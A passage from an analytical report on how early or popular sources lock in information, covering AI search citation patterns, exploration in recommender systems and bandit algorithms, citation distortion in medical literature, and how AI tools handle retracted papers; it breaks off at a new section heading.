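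Germano and colleagues showed 786 people a vertical list of twenty buttons for pictures of cats and dogs, with the dogs at the bottom, and asked each person to click on one. When the order was fixed, the dog pictures got 27 percent of clicks if there were 3 of them and 44 percent if there were 17. When the list reordered itself by popularity, 3 dog pictures got 71 percent and 17 got only 53 percent. Eight dog pictures got even more, 76 percent, probably because that group happened to include more dog lovers. Each version ran once, with about 100 people, so chance could have affected the figures.

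For a disputed fact, the effect could lift either a lone correction that informed readers look for or a false claim that a committed group wants to read. Germano and colleagues warn that removing some sites known for false news might increase the total traffic to those that remain.

### Where AI search finds its pages

When AI assistants search the web, they often use different pages from the ones an ordinary search would show. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to three Google services: ordinary search, the assistant Gemini, and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary results. On average, only 11 to 18 percent of all the pages that any two services returned for a query appeared in both lists. Random variation explains part of this, since two runs of the same query shared only 46 percent of their pages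 in Gemini, compared with 78 percent in ordinary search. Ordinary search engines also differ from each other, and in a smaller test Google's ordinary results resembled Bing's even less than they resembled those of the two AI services.

The AI services also relied less on popular sites, especially for the source they listed first. In ordinary search, the first result came from one of the world's 1,000 most popular sites for 53 percent of queries, compared with 40 percent for AI Overviews and 33 percent for Gemini. Some publishers contributed to this by blocking Google's AI crawler. Twenty-one did so, including the *New York Times*, the BBC and *Nature*, and Gemini never cited them.

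Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, likewise found that 53 percent of the sites behind AI Overviews were absent from Google's top ten results, and 27 percent from its top hundred. But when GPT-4o could choose whether to search, it cited very few pages, and those typically came from more popular sites than Google's results did.

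Whether AI search concentrates attention on fewer sites depends on the service. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI services with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. All six spread their citations somewhat more evenly over sites than the two search engines, but the difference from both was statistically clear only for Gemini and Grok. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that, across four Western assistants, the 25 most-cited sites received between 16 percent (Copilot) and 32 percent (Perplexity) of citations.

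Chinese services vary far more. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), 20 sites received 71 percent of the citations in Baidu's assistant Wenxin, but 21 percent in DeepSeek. Nearly a quarter of Wenxin's citations went to sites that Baidu owns, almost 14 times their share on other services. A company's commercial interest can therefore entrench a source even without links or clicks.

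*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) is the nearest modern counterpart to the 2006 traffic test. It covers the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. On a standard index of concentration, the visits Google sent to other websites were about 3.5 times as concentrated as those ChatGPT sent. Large sites such as Amazon and Reddit depended more on Google, while academic and reference sites did relatively better from ChatGPT. Within a single household, though, ChatGPT's visits were no more spread out than Google's, and in weeks with many visits they were more concentrated. ChatGPT's lower overall concentration evidently came from different households going to different sites, which fits Fortunato and colleagues' idea that the variety of people's interests evens out the traffic.

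### One answer in place of ten links

All these figures pool thousands of questions, but an error persists or disappears in the answers to a single question. For any one question, an assistant gives a correct but little-known page fewer chances to appear than a search engine does. The AI services that Zhang and colleagues tested cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the search engines returned 10.3. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a median of three for a small GPT model with web search. Fortunato and colleagues' estimate implies that about a fifth of the clicks on a list of ten results go to results four to ten. If an assistant reads only the top three, the pages below them have no influence on the answer.

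Disagreement among the pages is also harder to see in an AI answer. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that allow only a yes, a no or a mixed answer. In ordinary search, the top ten results all agreed for only 16 percent of the questions, so a reader who looked down the page would usually notice some disagreement. The AI services merged what they found into one answer, and only 26 percent of those answers were mixed. Their wording may also hide doubt. Huang and colleagues found that the GPT model used words such as "perhaps" 40 percent less often when it searched the web than when it answered from training alone.

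Few readers of ChatGPT's answers go on to check the sources. Shi and colleagues recorded a visit to an outside website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches. The comparison is rough, because many ChatGPT sessions involve no web search and some don't involve looking up facts. If the difference holds for factual questions, popular pages gain fewer visitors who might link to them, which weakens the loop that reinforces their popularity. But pages with corrections also get fewer visitors, and fewer readers compare them with the popular pages.

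Assistants vary their answers to the same question, so other claims occasionally appear. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, AI Overviews correctly answered no, then wrongly answered yes five minutes later. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, fifty times each from two countries. Two answers from the same assistant to the same question listed different items first 32 percent of the time.

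Nothing suggests that the assistants learn from this variation which answer is right, so it is not useful exploration. It also tends to leave a favorite in place. In seven cases out of ten, one item came first at least 40 percentage points more often than the runner-up. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also found that answers drawing on more of the same websites were only slightly more alike. A correction may therefore reach an assistant's list of sources without changing what it tells people.

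Narrow questions helped people find obscure pages in ordinary search, but they may offer less protection when AI services answer them. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared how AI services handled 108 questions about well-known products and organizations and 108 about obscure ones. For the obscure ones, the services relied on a concentrated set of shared sources. Any page in that set, accurate or mistaken, would reach the users of several assistants at once, so a reader who checked one assistant's answer by asking another might get the same error from the same page.

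## Recommender systems and the value of showing untested items

When several AI assistants keep drawing on the same few pages, nobody learns how good the other pages are. Companies that run recommender systems, the programs that choose which films, products or articles to show each user, faced this problem earlier. A recommender learns from clicks, and people can click only on what it shows them. The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some untested items to find out how good they are. Companies have tested it on services with very large audiences. It works when a user's reaction reveals an item's quality, as it does for a joke or a video, but a reader's reaction to a factual claim reveals much less about whether the claim is true.

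### Not shown or not wanted

Suppose two articles would each get clicks from 30 percent of the readers who see them, but a site shows A to 900 readers and B to 100. A gets 270 clicks and B gets 30, so a recommender that ranks by clicks will treat A as nine times as popular. Dividing each article's clicks by the number of times the site showed it corrects the mistake. This does not work for an article the site never showed, which has the same record of zero clicks as one that every reader ignored. Retraining on such records produces popularity bias, a system's tendency to show already popular items more than their quality or relevance warrants.

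Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, using 100 artificial users whose true tastes they knew. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user picked one item, weighing its appeal against its position in the recommended list. An item in tenth place had to appeal to the user about six times as much as the one in first place to be picked instead. The researchers tested four standard recommenders, which relied on overall popularity, item attributes, friends' choices, or tastes inferred from everyone's past choices. For comparison, they added a random recommender and an ideal one based on the users' true tastes.

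In one version of the simulation, Chaney and colleagues trained each recommender once, after 50 steps, and ran it for 50 more. In another, they retrained it at each of 90 steps on all the choices so far. They measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above its level under ideal recommendations, then fell back. With repeated retraining, it rose above the ideal level for every recommender except the random one and kept rising, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they got. Users whose choices converged most tended to benefit least. Users' tastes didn't change during the simulation, so the feedback loop must have caused the extra convergence. In a preliminary test, reweighting the records to offset the recommender's influence reduced the convergence and served users better.

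Recent changes to Netflix's recommender, which accounts for about 80 percent of viewing, have had the opposite effect. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day experiment on about 8.6 million subscribers in 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender, while the other received every improvement that Netflix, the researchers' employer, released in that time. The improvements reduced the concentration of recommendations by 5.7 percent and of plays by 1.2 percent, and increased viewing time by 0.37 percent. Plays shifted from the most popular 5 percent of titles to moderately popular ones, but the least popular half of the catalog barely gained.

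Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests popular titles when it has too little data to match a user with anything else. Better algorithms need less data, but there is still too little about a title that almost nobody has watched or a correction that has just been published. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation based on shopping and music data and found that wider use of recommendations can diversify what each person consumes while often concentrating total demand on popular items.

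### Dropping the better source after one bad draw

Mathematicians call the choice between known and untested options the bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine whose payout rate the gambler can learn only by playing. Suppose an assistant can answer a certain kind of question from source A, which is right 60 percent of the time, or from source B, which is right 80 percent of the time. The assistant doesn't know these figures. Assume for now that someone checks every answer immediately.

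A greedy system always uses the source with the best record so far. Suppose source A is right 60 percent of the time and source B 80 percent, and the system tests each once. There is a 12 percent chance (0.6 × 0.2) that A is right and B is wrong. B's record is then zero out of one, while A's average can never fall to zero because it includes a success, so the system never tries B again. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives this as the classic failure of greedy choice and reviews proofs that it remains fairly likely even after many initial tests. After ten tests of each source, for example, B still has about a 3 percent chance of having been right five times or fewer. A's record will tend towards 60 percent, so the system may then abandon B for good.

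This lock-in occurs without any imitation or popularity effects. The system could easily collect the evidence that B is better, but it has stopped doing so. Three standard methods prevent this.

**Epsilon-greedy** picks a source at random in a fixed fraction of cases, called epsilon, and otherwise uses the source with the best record. With epsilon at 10 percent, B gets at least one answer in twenty. If B's next two answers after its bad start are correct, its record rises to two out of three, ahead of A's long-run 60 percent. This would take about 40 answers on average. The system keeps using A for one answer in twenty even after B has proved better, so its accuracy levels off at 79 percent, compared with 80 percent for B alone and 60 percent for A alone.

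Optimism under uncertainty instead treats each source as if it were as good as it plausibly could be. A common version adds a bonus of √(2 ln *t* / *n*) to a source's average, where *t* is the number of answers so far and *n* is how many of them used that source. The system then picks the source with the highest total. A source that is rarely used keeps a large bonus, which grows slowly while the source goes unused. In the example, the system tries B again by the seventh answer even if A has been right every time. Each test of B raises *n* and shrinks its bonus, so its further use depends more on its record. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states the underlying principle that a few samples are never enough reason to discard an option that might be the best.

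Thompson sampling draws one accuracy figure for each source at random from the range that the source's record makes plausible, then uses the source with the higher draw. If every accuracy was equally plausible at the start, B has about a 17 percent chance of being chosen after its single failure. That chance is still about 16 percent once A has answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, because one failure is little evidence of B's accuracy. If B had instead been right in only 20 of 50 tests, its chance would be about 1 percent. Thompson sampling therefore mainly tests sources whose accuracy is still uncertain.

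Deliberate exploration isn't always worthwhile. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that greedy choice, which picks whatever has done best so far, can beat more careful methods when many options are nearly as good as the best and time is short. A greedy system may drop several good options after unlucky early results, but it soon finds another. Similarly, when dozens of pages state a fact accurately, the system can drop a few and still find the right answer. But when only one or two pages correct a widespread error, dropping a single page can remove the right answer altogether.

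### An urn with exploration

In the basic urn model, popularity alone decides what people copy. Exploration changes its long-run result. Take two equally good sources, a reinforcement exponent of 2, and a share *e* of choices that people make at random. If one source has a share *x* of past choices, it receives the next one with probability

*e*/2 + (1 − *e*) × *x*² / (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²).

The share stops drifting where this probability equals *x*. An even split always satisfies that condition. Any other solution must satisfy *x*² + (1 − *x*)² = 1 − *e*, which gives

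*x* = ½ ± ½√(1 − 2*e*).

When these uneven shares exist, they are stable and the even split is not, so early chance decides which source leads.

| Share of random choices, *e* | Stable share of the losing source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5 percent |
| 0.3 | 18 percent |
| 0.4 | 28 percent |
| 0.5 or more | 50 percent |

At *e* = 0.1, almost all of the loser's 5 percent comes from the random choices. Lock-in disappears only when people make half of their choices at random. With an exponent of 1, any exploration removes lock-in, because *e*/2 + (1 − *e*)*x* equals *x* only at one half. But the return to an even split is slow. At *e* = 0.1, halving the distance from it takes about a thousand times as many choices.

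A quality advantage for the correct source reduces the exploration needed to overturn a mistaken majority. Suppose the weight that source gets from popularity is multiplied by *q*. By the same calculation, with an exponent of 2, a mistaken majority can persist only while *e* is below about 0.38 if *q* = 1.2, or 0.23 if *q* = 2.

Random choice helps much less in the urn model than in the bandit example, where exploring 10 percent of the time was enough to make the better source the main one. The urn model counts choices without recording how they turned out. A bandit system uses each result to decide what to do next, so how much exploring helps depends on how well the system measures success.

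### What exploration gained and cost in live tests

Pandey and colleagues tested their idea for search rankings on a website of jokes and quotations. Over 45 days, 962 volunteers browsed a list of 1,000 items and voted on how funny they were. The site sorted the list by the number of "funny" votes. For a randomly chosen group of volunteers, it also inserted every item that nobody had yet viewed, in random order, from 21st place down. Items expired within 30 days, and new ones of equal quality replaced them. During the last 15 days, the proportion of votes that were "funny" was about 60 percent higher in this group than among the other volunteers. Each group had only one list, and early votes can make two such lists diverge, so chance may explain part of the difference.

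For search engines they recommended a milder scheme, based on simulations of a topic with 10,000 pages and 1,000 visits a day. The scheme fills about one place in ten with a page nobody has seen, starting from the first or second result. Starting from the second leaves the top result unchanged, as people often expect. The scheme takes some visits away from established good pages, and it helped little when traffic was so heavy that users would have found the good new pages anyway.

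*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports later and much larger tests at Google, on a short-form video platform with billions of users. In an ordinary experiment, some users get exploration and others don't, but both groups choose from the same videos. If the exploring users find a good new video, the recommender soon offers it to the others too, and the difference between the groups disappears. The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that 5 percent of users explored 5 percent of the videos and the comparison group had a separate set.

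The exploring group's recommender reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had gained enough positive reactions, it had to compete normally, and the researchers counted only its success after that point. In the exploring group, 119 percent more videos went on to collect over 100 positive reactions within a week than in the comparison group. Over three months, about 50 percent more videos passed each of three higher levels: 10,000, a million and ten million reactions.

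To test whether users benefit from a larger supply of successful videos, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the collection from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, with satisfaction predicted from surveys, fell roughly in line with the supply, and the loss grew over time. This evidence is indirect because removing videos at random differs from adding ones found through exploration.

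Recommending videos that the system is less certain about often lowers engagement in the short run, and ordinary experiments tend to find neutral or negative effects. A gentler method, which applied a form of Thompson sampling to the ranking of all candidates, avoided a visible loss, and the number of satisfied daily users rose over six weeks. However, the number of videos with early success grew by only 5 to 6 percent, far less than with reserved places.

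In a further experiment, Su and colleagues tested whether the data collected by showing some users untested videos helps users who aren't shown them. They trained one model on data from a system that explored and another on data from a system that didn't, then used both in the same recommender, with no exploration. Users served by the model trained on exploration data were more satisfied, and the gain grew over three months. A service can therefore explore on a small part of its traffic and use the data to improve recommendations for everyone else.

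### Recommenders built on language models

A language model's training text describes many items that few of a site's users have clicked on, so the model could in principle recommend them without waiting for clicks. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that unmodified language models often have weaker popularity bias than traditional recommenders but can also amplify it. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) detected this bias in language models by comparing how often less popular items appeared among the models' correct and mistaken predictions.

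*LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect amplification in recommenders built on the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It shows that these recommenders can turn a small difference in how often items occur in the data into a more than proportional difference in exposure, as a reinforcement exponent above 1 does. When a platform retrains on choices that the recommender has influenced, the least popular items can disappear first. The paper doesn't measure how strong these effects are in any deployed system.

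In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) simulated such retraining over five rounds with data on films, books and local businesses. They used language models in three ways: to invent extra user choices for items that had none, to write profiles of users and items, and to make the recommendations directly. In each round, the simulated users accepted everything the system recommended, and the simulation added those choices to the training data.

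When the models supplied invented choices or profiles, the system recommended items that were on average more popular than the ones people had actually chosen. Inventing choices for neglected items did not prevent this. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the bias came from the language model, because a conventional recommender made the final selection. When a language model recommended items directly, popularity bias stayed the same or fell slightly, but 4 to 13 percent of its recommendations were not in the catalog. This kind of variety would be harmful in an assistant that cites sources.

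The direct recommender also relied increasingly on a history made up partly of its own recommendations. For 86 to 92 percent of users, the past item that the model weighted most heavily was one that the system had recommended earlier in the simulation. When Park and colleagues replaced half of the accepted recommendations with people's real choices, the figure fell to between 45 and 65 percent. With this change, the system's predictions of real choices on the film data improved over the five rounds instead of declining. The experiment is best read as a stress test, because real users don't accept every suggestion and the main runs used older models, GPT-4o and the small OPT-6.7B.

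Language models can also help a recommender explore. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) notes that earlier exploration methods learned which new topics to try from patterns in the platform's existing records, and so remained subject to the loop. Its system uses Gemini to suggest new interests. In live tests on a video platform, the system's recommendations were more novel and of better quality. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), a language model described each user's known interests and some untested ones. The platform drew one of each for every request, and over more than 30 days users explored more topics that were new to them.

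### Exploration for an AI assistant

An assistant could explore by searching for a question in several wordings, including one that asks for corrections to the expected answer. Even small changes in wording would reach different pages, since Grossman and colleagues found that minor edits to a query changed the sources of AI Overviews more than those of ordinary search. The assistant could also choose pages with different origins instead of the closest matches, which may all derive from one article. Or it could occasionally include a source that it has rarely cited.

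Showing untested items is riskier in an assistant than in a list of search results. A person can skip one untested page among ten, but if an assistant reads only three pages, an untested one makes up a third of its evidence. If the untested page is right but the other two repeat a mistake, an assistant that follows the majority will still give the wrong answer, and the system may record the untested page as unhelpful. It would be safer to test unfamiliar sources in the background, without changing the answers people receive.

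Kirsten and colleagues report that Perplexity's Sonar model already cites less popular sites than Google's ordinary search does, with a median popularity rank of 5,647 against 2,352. Like random variation in answers, citing less popular sites counts as exploration only if the system learns which sites were right.

The main difficulty is that clicks don't show whether an answer is true. People can judge a joke or a video directly, but a reader who asks for a date generally can't tell a correct one from a plausible mistake. Suppose readers approve of 75 percent of the answers based on source A, whose pages sound certain, and 70 percent of those based on source B, which is right more often but full of qualifications. Epsilon-greedy, optimism and Thompson sampling will all learn to prefer A. A greedy system might settle on B by luck, but a system that explores well will reliably settle on A because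 readers approve of it more often.

Checking answers against primary documents would supply the missing signal, but it takes work. To reliably distinguish a source that is right 80 percent of the time from one that is right 60 percent of the time, a checker needs about 80 verified answers from each. If the second source is right 75 percent of the time, the checker needs about 1,100 from each. The answers also have to reflect the sources they cite. Grossman and colleagues mention earlier research that found a quarter of AI search citations did not support the sentence they accompanied, so a system could easily credit or blame the wrong page.

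An assistant's developer can settle a single disputed fact without estimating how reliable each source is in general. For example, a birth register can settle a date of birth even if many pages give a different one. But the developer first has to know which dates to look up. Exploration can help, because an unfamiliar page that contradicts the usual answer identifies a claim worth checking.

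## Medical claims built on a few early papers

A developer who wants to settle a disputed fact has to find the primary document behind it. In medicine, that document is usually a report of an experiment, and journals expect authors who repeat a claim to cite such a report. These citations are a dated record of what each author relied on. Researchers have used them to study two claims that authors repeated for more than a decade, although the original papers contained reasons for doubt.

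### One claim in 242 papers

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease of uncertain cause. Many researchers came to believe that patients' muscle fibers produce beta-amyloid, a protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the muscle too. This belief guided research and treatment trials. Greenberg (2009) traced the evidence for it in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*.

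Greenberg, a neurologist, searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, for English-language articles that might mention muscle disease together with beta-amyloid or the molecules from which cells make it. The search found 766 papers, 242 of which discussed these molecules in inclusion body myositis. He copied out every statement about the claim, listed the papers cited for it, and built a network with papers as points and citations as links. He also noted whether each paper contained experimental data on patients' muscle, and whether each citation supported the claim, criticized it or was neutral. A colleague checked 17 percent of the papers, including all those with muscle data.

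By October 2007 the network held 675 citations, of which 636 were supportive, 21 critical and 18 neutral. Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another through the papers in between, and found 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. Path counts exaggerate an imbalance because the number of citations at each step is multiplied by the number at the next. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, there are 14 citations but 40 paths from the papers to the experiments.

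Ten papers with experimental data are central to the case. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim. They didn't report how many muscle fibers were affected, and their tests could not reliably distinguish beta-amyloid from the larger protein that contains it. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibers.

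Authors nevertheless gave the four supportive papers 94 percent of the 214 citations to this group, and the six critical papers 6 percent. All ten papers had appeared by about 1995, so being first doesn't explain the difference. Authors left out the critical data even though no later paper refuted them.

### Bias, amplification and invention

Greenberg names three ways in which citation gave the claim more authority than its evidence justified. **Citation bias** is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Seventeen papers presented cells or animals altered to overproduce the protein as models of the disease. Of their 32 citations to experiments on patients, 31 went to the four supportive papers. The laboratory that wrote the supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones, so the bias was against the findings rather than the people who reported them. One of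 those two never appeared in the laboratory's citations again, though its members made 104 citations to other experimental papers on the subject.

**Amplification** is the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold. One review article lay on 63 percent of all paths, and four reviews by the same research group together lay on 95 percent. A reader following references from almost anywhere in the network would pass through these reviews to the same four experiments.

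**Invention** is the creation of apparent facts through citation. One early paper suggested that certain beta-amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it to support the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations for the idea that beta-amyloid comes first, nine were to papers that did not discuss the order of events. In another case, a laboratory found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Three papers cited this result as confirmation, and over ten years their citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

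Greenberg found the same habits in grant proposals. Of nine successful proposals he obtained from the US National Institutes of Health, eight contained citation bias or invention.

He then altered the network to test how much the bias mattered. Wherever authors had cited supportive data, he added citations to the critical papers then available on the same point. He ranked the papers before and after with the kind of algorithm search engines use to find authoritative pages. In the real network, all the top ten papers supported the claim, and six of them had no data on it. In the altered network, five of the six critical papers also ranked as authorities.

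Greenberg's citation network shows that confidence in the claim lasted for twelve years after contrary evidence appeared, which is a form of lock-in. It doesn't prove the claim false, since Greenberg did no experiments of his own. The evidence for path dependence is weaker, because the reviews came mainly from one group with an interest in the claim. With the same reviewers, the outcome might well have been the same even if early events had gone differently.

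### Five sentences about hospital patients

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Porter and Jick. According to a *BMJ* editorial by Becker, the letter reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had received narcotics. The patients stayed in hospital only briefly, and the letter contained no evidence about people who take opioids at home for months for a bad back or arthritis.

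In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (2017), Leung, Macdonald and colleagues found 608 papers that had cited the letter. According to Inverse, 439 of these, or 72 percent, used it as evidence that prescribing opioids was safe. The Washington Times (2017) reports that 491, or 81 percent, did not mention that the patients were in hospital. The letter states this and is only five sentences long. CBS News quotes one author who wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

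The letter was not clearly wrong, although David Juurlink, who led the analysis, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out missed cases. The larger error was to apply its result to patients it did not cover. This resembles invention in Greenberg's sense, because authors cited a real source for something it did not establish.

Citations rose considerably after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995, fifteen years after the letter. The letter's early publication alone can't explain that rise. Juurlink says that manufacturers used the letter to convince doctors that addiction was not a concern, so commercial promotion probably drove much of the increase. Leung and colleagues conclude that the pattern of citation contributed to the opioid crisis in North America. Their count shows what authors wrote, but it can't separate the letter's effect on prescribing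 from that of the marketing around it.

### How much being first is worth

Neither case isolates the advantage of being early. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, estimated it with a version of Price's model of cumulative advantage that adds a constant, *r*, to every paper's citation count so that uncited papers also have a chance. If *t* is a paper's place in the order of publication, from 0 for the first to 1 for the latest, its expected number of citations is

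*r*(*t*^(−1/(α − 1)) − 1),

where α describes how unequal the citation counts are. Newman collected 2,407 papers on the theory of networks from 1998 to 2008 and estimated *r* = 6.38 and α = 2.28 from the citation counts, without using the order of publication. With these values, a paper 1 percent of the way through the sequence should have about 227 citations, one 10 percent of the way through should have 32, and one at the midpoint fewer than 5.

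The real papers followed the predicted curve closely. The earliest tenth averaged 101 citations each. The second tenth, published only a little later, averaged 26, and the latest tenth averaged 0.08.

Newman's sample favors early papers to some extent, because it consists of five well-known early papers and the papers that cite them, but this can't account for the whole effect. Even if all five belonged to the first tenth and each had 2,623 citations, the most of any paper in the sample, the other papers in that tenth would still average about 47. A separate analysis, *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016), reports that Barabási and Albert's original paper on such networks has almost ten times the citations predicted by the trend among 692 later papers.

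Exceptions to the pattern suggest that content matters too. One paper from 2006 had only 63 citations, but it stood further above the average for its date than the most cited paper did. Papers on stem cells in the adult brain had no first-mover advantage. Newman argues that this is because they belonged to an established field, where authors already had plenty of other work to cite.

A first paper may also deserve its citations, since authors properly credit whoever raised a subject. The advantage becomes a problem when a later paper shows that the first was mistaken, because the correction starts with no citations while the first paper already has many. In Greenberg's network, even an early correction failed because the widely read reviews did not mention it.

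### Citations after a retraction

A retraction is the strongest correction a journal can issue. It withdraws the paper, and databases such as PubMed label the paper as retracted. Not every retraction concerns a false result. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, classified the reasons given for about 12,650 retractions, many of which had more than one. About 27 percent of the notices mentioned errors or unreliable results, 22 percent a paper mill or manipulated peer review, and 11 percent plagiarism. A journal may also retract a paper for what it cites, as one did with a paper that cited an invented disease.

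Citations fall after a retraction but rarely stop. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) summarizes work by Kühberger and colleagues, who found that retracted papers received about 60 percent fewer citations than papers that remained in good standing. Gracia drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 in OpenAlex, an open index of research papers. Of those, 53 percent were cited at least once by a work published a year or more after the retraction. Most had very few of these late citations, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that 30 percent of 792 papers had more citations after retraction than before, though that comparison depends on how quickly the journals retracted the papers.

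Authors who cite a retracted paper seldom mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed. In freely available articles, they found 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after the year of its retraction, and only 722, or 5.4 percent, acknowledged the retraction. Authors cited the papers in much the same way as they had before the retraction. Some may have saved a copy years earlier or taken the reference from someone else's list, and neither would necessarily show that the paper had been retracted.

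Retracted information can also spread through articles that don't cite the retracted paper. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study that examined articles citing one retracted paper after its retraction, and then 161 citations to those articles. In 23 of the 161, the citing article relied on the retracted information without citing the retracted paper. A program that checks reference lists for retracted papers would not flag these cases.

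### Retracted papers in AI answers

Language models learn from the same literature. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79 percent of a sample of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. He based the estimate on matching titles and years, and had one AI model do most of the reading. He also co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool. He did not show that any model's errors came from the collections he examined.

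Models that can't search the web rarely identify retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three freely downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-publicized papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18 percent as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16 percent, and DeepSeek R1 12 percent. When the models did identify a retraction, the reason they gave for it was usually wrong.

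The three models also tended to miss the same papers. There were 125 that none of them recognized, compared with about 98 expected if their answers had been independent. Asking a second model is therefore a weaker check than it appears.

A model may also endorse the retracted finding. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 217 papers that had drawn wide attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had been corrected or questioned. The researchers made each request 30 times, and none of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were wholly or partly positive, and the model called a claim false in only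 1 percent. One claim the model endorsed, about the earliest species of cheetah, came from a paper that relied on a forged fossil and was retracted in 2012.

Assistants that find the right paper do better, but not reliably. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked assistants questions based on the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers, such as which study had reached a certain result. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in about 47. Grok 3 based 69 on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 based only one answer on a retracted paper, but it invented references in 82.

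These questions led the models straight to the retracted papers. Hammer and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. Between June and September 2025, they tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five recent ones. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether the paper had been retracted and why.

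| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers included in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools at the bottom were built for research. Hammer and colleagues suggest that their databases may be slow to add new retractions. With only 15 papers, the differences among the other six tools could be due to chance. A low number in the last column may mean only that a tool did not find the paper. Subscription versions and later models may do better.

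Chatbots are also unreliable at checking reference lists for retracted papers. Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, including 50 retracted and 50 valid ones by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5 percent of those by other people named J. Boldt. They seem to have associated retraction with the author more than with particular papers. False alarms were very rare in Thelwall's test, which had no such association to mislead them.

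Much of the problem comes from missing retraction labels. *MIT Technology Review* tested several research tools in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Consensus cited 18 of the papers without a warning, but only five after its developers added better retraction data. In a small test described in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay found that the tool Undermind could identify a retraction only when the word "retracted" appeared in the title it had on file.

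Gracia's tests on corrected European laws support the same conclusion. Five models saw an original passage beside its correction and chose the correction 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. When labels identified the correction and gave the dates, the four larger models chose it at least 99 percent of the time. A label is easier for a model to use in its input than in its training data, which favors checking retraction databases when the model answers. None of these tests measured whether AI answers that don't flag retractions lead people to cite retracted papers more often.

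### Where science did correct itself

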